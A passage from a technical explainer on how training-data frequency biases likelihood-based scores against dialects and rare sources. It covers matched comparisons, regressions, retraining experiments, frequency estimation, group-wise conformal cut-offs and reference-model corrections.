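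That variation complicates the most direct study of database growth. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested 14 models trained the same way on successive yearly snapshots of a protein database, from 2011 to 2024. Average performance did not rise steadily, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences. Only one model was trained per year, so some of the fluctuation may come from the random seed. The clearer result is that proteins with many known relatives tended to benefit from later snapshots, while those with few showed weak or declining trends. For beta-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6.

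More data may therefore not help with the proteins that need it most unless biologists choose what to sequence. Correcting the score costs less than sequencing more proteins. In *From Likelihood to Fitness*, Pugh and colleagues (2025) adjusted likelihoods for the effects of shared ancestry and uneven sampling, and the largest protein models then became the most accurate. Those models apparently contained useful information about mutations that the uncorrected score had obscured.

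## Testing a score for the confound and choosing a correction

Developers who score text rarely have the kind of counts that biologists have for each species, so they need other ways to measure how much training frequency affects their scores. The easiest test compares texts that differ only in source. A regression can then show whether the scores correlate with training share, but only retraining a model with a different share can prove that the share is the cause.

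### Comparing matched texts

A good matched comparison uses four versions of each test text: an acceptable and a defective one in the standard variety, and the same two in the dialect. For a quality filter, the defective version might contain garbled sentences. The difference in score between the two acceptable versions is the penalty for dialect. The difference between the acceptable and defective versions within one variety measures how well the score detects defects in that variety. A different cut-off for the dialect can correct the penalty only if the score still separates acceptable from defective dialect texts.

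Word frequency can affect the first of these gaps much more than the second. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for 67 grammatical patterns, using common, rare or very rare words. The typical very rare word was about 160 times rarer than the typical common one. The log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences was on average 2.58 lower with very rare words than with common ones. The models' accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, because the two sentences in a pair contain nearly the same words and most of the frequency effect cancels. Accuracy fell most on pairs that depend on knowing how a particular word is used, such as whether a verb can take an object.

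The versions must also mean the same thing. Yang checked this with a model that measures similarity in meaning. The rule-made dialect texts scored above 0.98 against their SAE originals and the AAE tweets scored 0.92, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. This rules out gross mismatches, but the measure is imprecise, since SAE tweets with some letters randomly swapped scored 0.96, higher than the AAE tweets. Speakers of the dialect should therefore check the pairs too.

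Without matching, an auditor can mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference between groups. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), which examines detectors of machine-written Russian, argues that part of a measured group effect may come from the conditions in which the group usually writes. Such conditions, like a formal register or a rigid template, can apply to anyone's writing.

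A matched comparison can show that a score penalises acceptable text from one source, but not whether rarity, source entropy or tokenization caused the penalty. A developer who only wants a fair cut-off for a quality filter may not need to know the cause, since none of the three is a defect in the text. It matters more to someone deciding whether to collect more dialect text for training.

### Regressing the score on training share

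With many sources, an auditor can fit an equation such as

loss = a + b × quality + c × ln(training share) + d × length + e × tokens per word

A negative c means that rarer sources have higher losses even when the other variables are equal. If c were −0.05, a source with a thousandth of another's share would have a loss about 0.35 nats higher.

*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) applies a simpler regression to small models trained on either speech to children or Wikipedia. The regression uses word frequency in a model's training corpus to predict the difference between the probabilities the model gives a verb in a grammatical and an ungrammatical context. The paper treats R², the share of variation that the regression explains, as a measure of how much the model depends on frequency. In German, the models trained on speech to children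 did slightly better at grammar but depended more on frequency. R² also depends on how much the test words vary in frequency, so it is comparable only between models tested on the same words.

A regression across sources provides less evidence than you would expect from the number of texts, because every text from a source has the same training share. With 100,000 texts from 12 sources, there are only 12 values of training share. Rare sources may also be inherently less predictable, in which case c will include some source entropy.

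Using several models with different, known training data reduces this problem. The auditor can then give each source i and each model m its own constant:

loss of model m on source i = aᵢ + bₘ + c × ln(hᵢₘ)

The constant aᵢ accounts for the source's entropy, and bₘ accounts for the model's overall strength. The estimate of c now comes from sources whose share differs between models. The six models in *Paloma*, each trained on a different corpus, would suit this design. Sources with a share of zero need separate treatment because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

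If raters mark dialect down as poor writing, controlling for their quality ratings will hide part of the penalty. Tokens per word is partly a result of rarity, because tokenizers give common words their own tokens. Controlling for it can therefore remove some of the effect the auditor wants to measure, so it makes sense to fit the equation both with and without that variable.

### Retraining with a different share

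To prove the confound directly, a researcher can train small models that differ only in how much dialect text they see. The dialect's share of the training data might range from 0.01% up to the standard variety's share. The extra dialect text should replace text from a third source, so that the amount of standard text stays constant. The tokenizer, the total number of tokens and the test texts should also stay constant. Each share needs several models with different random seeds, since Hou and colleagues found that the seed alone can change a protein's loss by more than half a nat. Khan and colleagues averaged their Québec French results over three seeds.

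Suppose such an experiment narrowed the gap between dialect and standard text from 0.56 to 0.20 nats. Scarcity would then account for 0.36 nats of the gap in these models, and the remaining 0.20 would come from other causes, such as source entropy.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on true and false statements instead of dialects. The share of pairs in which a very small model preferred the true version depended on how common coherent false statements were in training:

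| False statements in the training data | Pairs in which the model preferred the true version |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2% |
| 60% | 27.8% |
| 70% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% |

When the errors were random, the model still preferred the true version in 59.9% of pairs, even though 90% of the data was false. The paper does not take this as a preference for truth, because random errors come in many forms and each form is rare. The same could apply to a dialect without a fixed spelling, even if it makes up a larger share of the training data, because that share is divided among many variants.

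An experiment that only adds training text can overstate the effect of scarcity. In *TharuChat* (2026), fine-tuning on 779 examples lowered a model's perplexity on Tharu, a language with little digital text, from above 88 to 6.42, a drop in loss of at least 2.6 nats. But the data were synthetic, and the test examples seem to have come from the same collection as the training examples, so part of the drop could come from learning the collection's format. Testing the model on natural Tharu text as well would separate this effect from that of seeing more Tharu.

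Retraining shows how share of the training data affects models of the size tested. Larger models may respond differently, as the mixed results of Shukor and colleagues suggest.

### Estimating training frequency

Both the regression and the design of a retraining experiment require an estimate of the source's current share. For open corpora, search tools can count any word or phrase exactly. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for four corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. It uses a **suffix array**, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The two entries that start with "ana" are adjacent, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

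That index stores tokens, whereas *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes raw bytes, so an auditor can search for a spelling such as "buildin'" without considering how a tokenizer splits it. The compressed index is 44% the size of the original text. It covers 46 terabytes, including the Pile, DCLM-Baseline and three Common Crawl collections from early 2025, and anyone can search it online.

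A phrase count still has to be converted into the dialect's share of the training corpus. Suppose a dialect phrase occurs 50 times per million words in a sample of genuine dialect writing and 0.0035 times per million in the corpus. If nobody else used the phrase, the dialect's share would be 0.0035 / 50, or 0.007%. Any use by other writers makes this an overestimate. Lyrics also complicate the count. Deas and colleagues found that 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAE shared eight-token sequences with hip hop songs, and lyrics may not represent how people normally write. Using several phrases and reading some of the matches will give a more reliable figure.

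A dialect classifier provides another estimate, which needs correcting for both kinds of error:

true share = labelled share × fraction of labels that are correct / fraction of dialect texts found

In C4, the classifier labelled 0.07% of documents as AAE, and about 42% of those labels were correct. The true share would be 0.03% if the classifier had found every AAE document and 0.06% if it had found half of them.

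For closed corpora, the tokenizer can reveal the mixture of languages. Most tokenizers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in their training data, which leaves an ordered list of merges. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this list to work backwards. If αᵢ is the unknown share of language i and cᵢ(p) is how often pair p occurs in a sample of that language, the pair m chosen at each step must satisfy

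Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p

Thousands of these inequalities narrow down the shares. Because samples never match the real data exactly, the program finds the shares that violate the inequalities least. The method estimated that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code.

On tokenizers with known mixtures of 112 languages, the method's typical error was about 0.014 percentage points. That is very small for a major language but twice as large as a share of 0.007%. For five types of English text, such as books and academic papers, the typical error was about 1.3 points, so the method looks unsuitable for a rare English dialect. Developers may also train the tokenizer on a different mixture from the one they use to train the model.

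Word frequencies are easier to approximate. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes estimating them from public corpora, then refining the estimates with stories that the closed model completes. Generated text is more likely to misrepresent how common a dialect is in the training data, because a company may have tuned its chatbot to answer in standard English.

If the model's weights are public, its internal representations offer some evidence of how often terms appeared in its training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that for facts such as countries' capitals, a simple linear formula reproduced the model's step from one term to the other better when the two had appeared together more often in training (correlation 0.82). They used such measurements to predict how often terms had appeared, more accurately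 than from log-probabilities, and the method also worked on a model with different training data. It also avoids the circularity of estimating frequency from log-probabilities and then correlating the estimate with likelihood. But the method has been shown to work only for names and facts, and its estimates are approximate.

### A worked example with two cut-offs

Suppose a filter rejects text with high loss. The 0.56-nat gap between acceptable SAE and AAE text is the average Yang measured, and the other numbers in this example are invented. Losses in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a defect adds 0.94 nats in either variety.

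| Text | Mean loss | Flagged above 3.64 | Flagged with a separate dialect cut-off of 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, standard | 3.00 | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptable, dialect | 3.56 | 44% | 10% |
| Defective, standard | 3.94 | 73% | 73% |
| Defective, dialect | 4.50 | 96% | 73% |

The single cut-off catches more defective dialect text only because it flags more dialect text of every kind. Out of 1,000 dialect texts, 50 of them defective, it flags 48 defective and about 415 acceptable ones. The separate, higher cut-off flags 36 defective and 95 acceptable ones, so it misses 12 more defective texts but flags about 320 fewer acceptable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Missing an attack on a chatbot may be much worse than keeping a garbled web page.

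The separate cut-off treats both varieties equally in this example because the defect adds the same amount of loss to both. If defective text had a mean loss of 4.50 in either variety, as random strings might, the filter would catch 96% of it in standard text but only 73% in dialect, so dialect readers would be less protected even though the false-positive rates were equal.

The correction also depends on recognising the dialect. If a classifier mistakes defective standard text for dialect, the higher cut-off catches only 30% of it. An attacker could exploit this by adding a few dialect spellings.

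### Guarantees for each group

In practice, developers have to set cut-offs from a sample, without knowing the true distributions. **Conformal calibration** does this without assuming that they are normal. For a new text x and m acceptable calibration texts, it computes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration texts with a loss at least as high as x's) / (m + 1)

and flags x if p(x) is at most α, the intended false-positive rate. With 99 calibration texts and α at 10%, the filter flags x only if its loss is among the ten highest of the 100. If x is an acceptable text from the same population as the calibration texts, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of flagging it is at most 10%.

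This guarantee is an average over the whole population. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that it allows too many errors in one subgroup if another has fewer. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) set a single log-likelihood cut-off for a detector of machine-written text, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate on a mixture of human texts, each 50 tokens long. The detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

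Calibrating each group separately, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, gives every group its own guarantee, provided that the groups do not overlap. Janga and Zhan applied the idea to text length. A cut-off for Binoculars set on 200-token passages flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages, whereas separate cut-offs kept the average near 5% at every length they tested. Even so, Binoculars, the best of the three detectors, caught only 59% of machine-written passages with 200 tokens and 10.5% of those with 10. Janga and Zhan therefore have the system withhold its verdict at lengths where it detects too few machine-written passages.

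Other evidence favours separate cut-offs. *READER* (2026) reports that most existing detectors lost accuracy when they had to use one cut-off for all domains. However, both the shared and the separate cut-offs were chosen using the test data, so all the results look better than they would in use. In *CCI4.0*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) filtered data by sorting text into 26 domains and removing the 0.5% with the highest loss from each.

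Real groups overlap, since a text can be both AAE and a forum post. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a simple rule: calibrate each group and use the highest cut-off that applies to the text. Every group keeps its guarantee, but the filter becomes more lenient and misses more defects. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead calibrate all the groups together. For a group G that makes up a fraction P(G) of the population, one version of their method guarantees that

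α − k / ((n + 1) P(G)) ≤ false-positive rate in G ≤ α

where k is the number of groups and n is the number of calibration texts. With 10 groups, 10,000 texts and α at 10%, the rate for a group that makes up half the population is between 9.8% and 10%. For a group that makes up 1%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so the formula does not exclude a filter that never flags the group. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly 10% in every group.

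A random sample of 10,000 texts would contain, on average, fewer than one text in a dialect with a share of 0.007%, so a developer has to collect acceptable dialect texts on purpose. A small collection can produce a poor cut-off. When Janga and Zhan repeatedly drew 100 calibration texts for a 5% target, the actual false-positive rate usually fell between 1.9% and 9.8%, and with 1,500 texts, between 4.3% and 6.0%. The basic guarantee holds on average over such draws. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound for the particular sample drawn, but its margin of error is inversely proportional to the group's share.

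Many people mix language varieties within a text, and a classifier may be unsure which variety other texts use. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows a text to belong partly to a group, so it could count as 60% African American English (AAE). The method's error shrinks with the square root of the average number of samples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The paper tested the method on detecting toxic comments, among other tasks.

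When nobody has labelled the groups, a program can look for clusters instead. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) does this for images of faces and sets a cut-off for each cluster to maximise accuracy in the cluster where it is lowest. Clustering text might separate topics instead of dialects, so AAE and SAE posts about cooking would still share a cut-off. Some choice of groups is unavoidable because, as Gibbs and colleagues note, no method can guarantee an exact error rate for every possible input without further assumptions.

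### What a reference model cancels

Subtracting a reference model's loss avoids the need to label dialects when the filter is in use. Write H for a source's entropy and e for a model's excess loss on it. On acceptable text from source i, the scoring model A and the reference model R have average losses of

L_A(i) = Hᵢ + e_A(i)

L_R(i) = Hᵢ + e_R(i)

Subtracting the second from the first removes Hᵢ. For each model, let g be its excess loss on the dialect minus its excess loss on the standard variety, which is the gap in how well it has learned the two. The dialect penalty is then

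for model A alone: (H_dialect − H_standard) + g_A

after subtracting the reference model's loss: g_A − g_R

If both models have the same gap, the penalty disappears. If the gaps differ, the difference becomes a new bias. Take the invented retraining result from above, in which 0.20 nats of the 0.56 came from source entropy and 0.36 from scarcity:

| Reference model | g_R | Remaining dialect penalty |
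|---|---|---|
| Same gap as the scoring model | 0.36 | 0 |
| Knows the dialect better | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Knows both varieties equally well | 0 | 0.36 |
| Knows the dialect much worse | 0.80 | −0.44 |

A reference model that has learned the dialect well makes a poor correction because it removes only the difference in entropy. Background and complexity corrections can leave most of g_A in place for the same reason. A reference model trained almost entirely on standard text overcorrects and gives the dialect a bonus of 0.44 nats, so defective dialect text would pass too easily. SLOR can also overcorrect.

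The subtraction also removes some or all of the signal from real defects. If a defect adds b_A to the scoring model's loss and b_R to the reference model's, it contributes only b_A − b_R to the corrected score. When garbled text raises both losses equally, the defect disappears from the score along with the dialect penalty. A useful reference model therefore needs the same loss gaps between varieties as the scoring model, but its loss must change by a different amount when the defect is present. The base version of a fine-tuned model can meet both conditions if the fine-tuning data are all acceptable and include both varieties.

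### Choosing between corrections

| Correction | What it removes | Real signal it may also remove | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a reference model's loss | Whatever raises both models' losses equally | Defects that surprise both models equally | No labels in use, but matched texts to check the reference model |
| Learned adjustment | The part of the score that chosen features predict | Defects that tend to occur with those features | Texts from every variety with quality labels |
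| Cut-offs within groups | Differences in average score between groups | Real differences in quality between groups | A group label for every text and acceptable examples from each group |
| Training on more of the rare source | Excess loss due to scarcity | The warning that an input is unfamiliar | Text known to come from the source |
| Direct classifier | The explicit use of likelihood | Signs of new defects that its examples lack | Acceptable and defective examples from every variety |

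A learned adjustment suits a developer who has quality labels but cannot assign texts to clear groups. MORCELA is a simple example with two fitted parameters. *MoSEs* (2025) uses logistic regression, trained on texts labelled as human or machine-written, to predict a separate cut-off for each text from its style. If most of the misspelled texts in the labelled data are spam, a learned adjustment could penalise misspelling in general, which would increase the penalty for dialect spelling.

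Of these corrections, only adding training text improves the model's predictions of the dialect. It does not remove differences in source entropy, and it is slower and more expensive than changing a cut-off. A detector of machine-written text would also need a new cut-off afterwards, or it would flag more human dialect writing.

Replacing likelihood with a direct classifier can shift the errors to other writers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* finds that trained detectors of machine-written text wrongly flag almost no dialect text when researchers set them to catch the same share of machine text. But formal essays by native speakers were still flagged too often with every model design and remedy in the paper. To avoid being flagged, such an essay would have to be less typical than the writing of up to 76% of people. A developer who switches to a classifier should therefore repeat the matched comparison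 on both dialect and formal prose.
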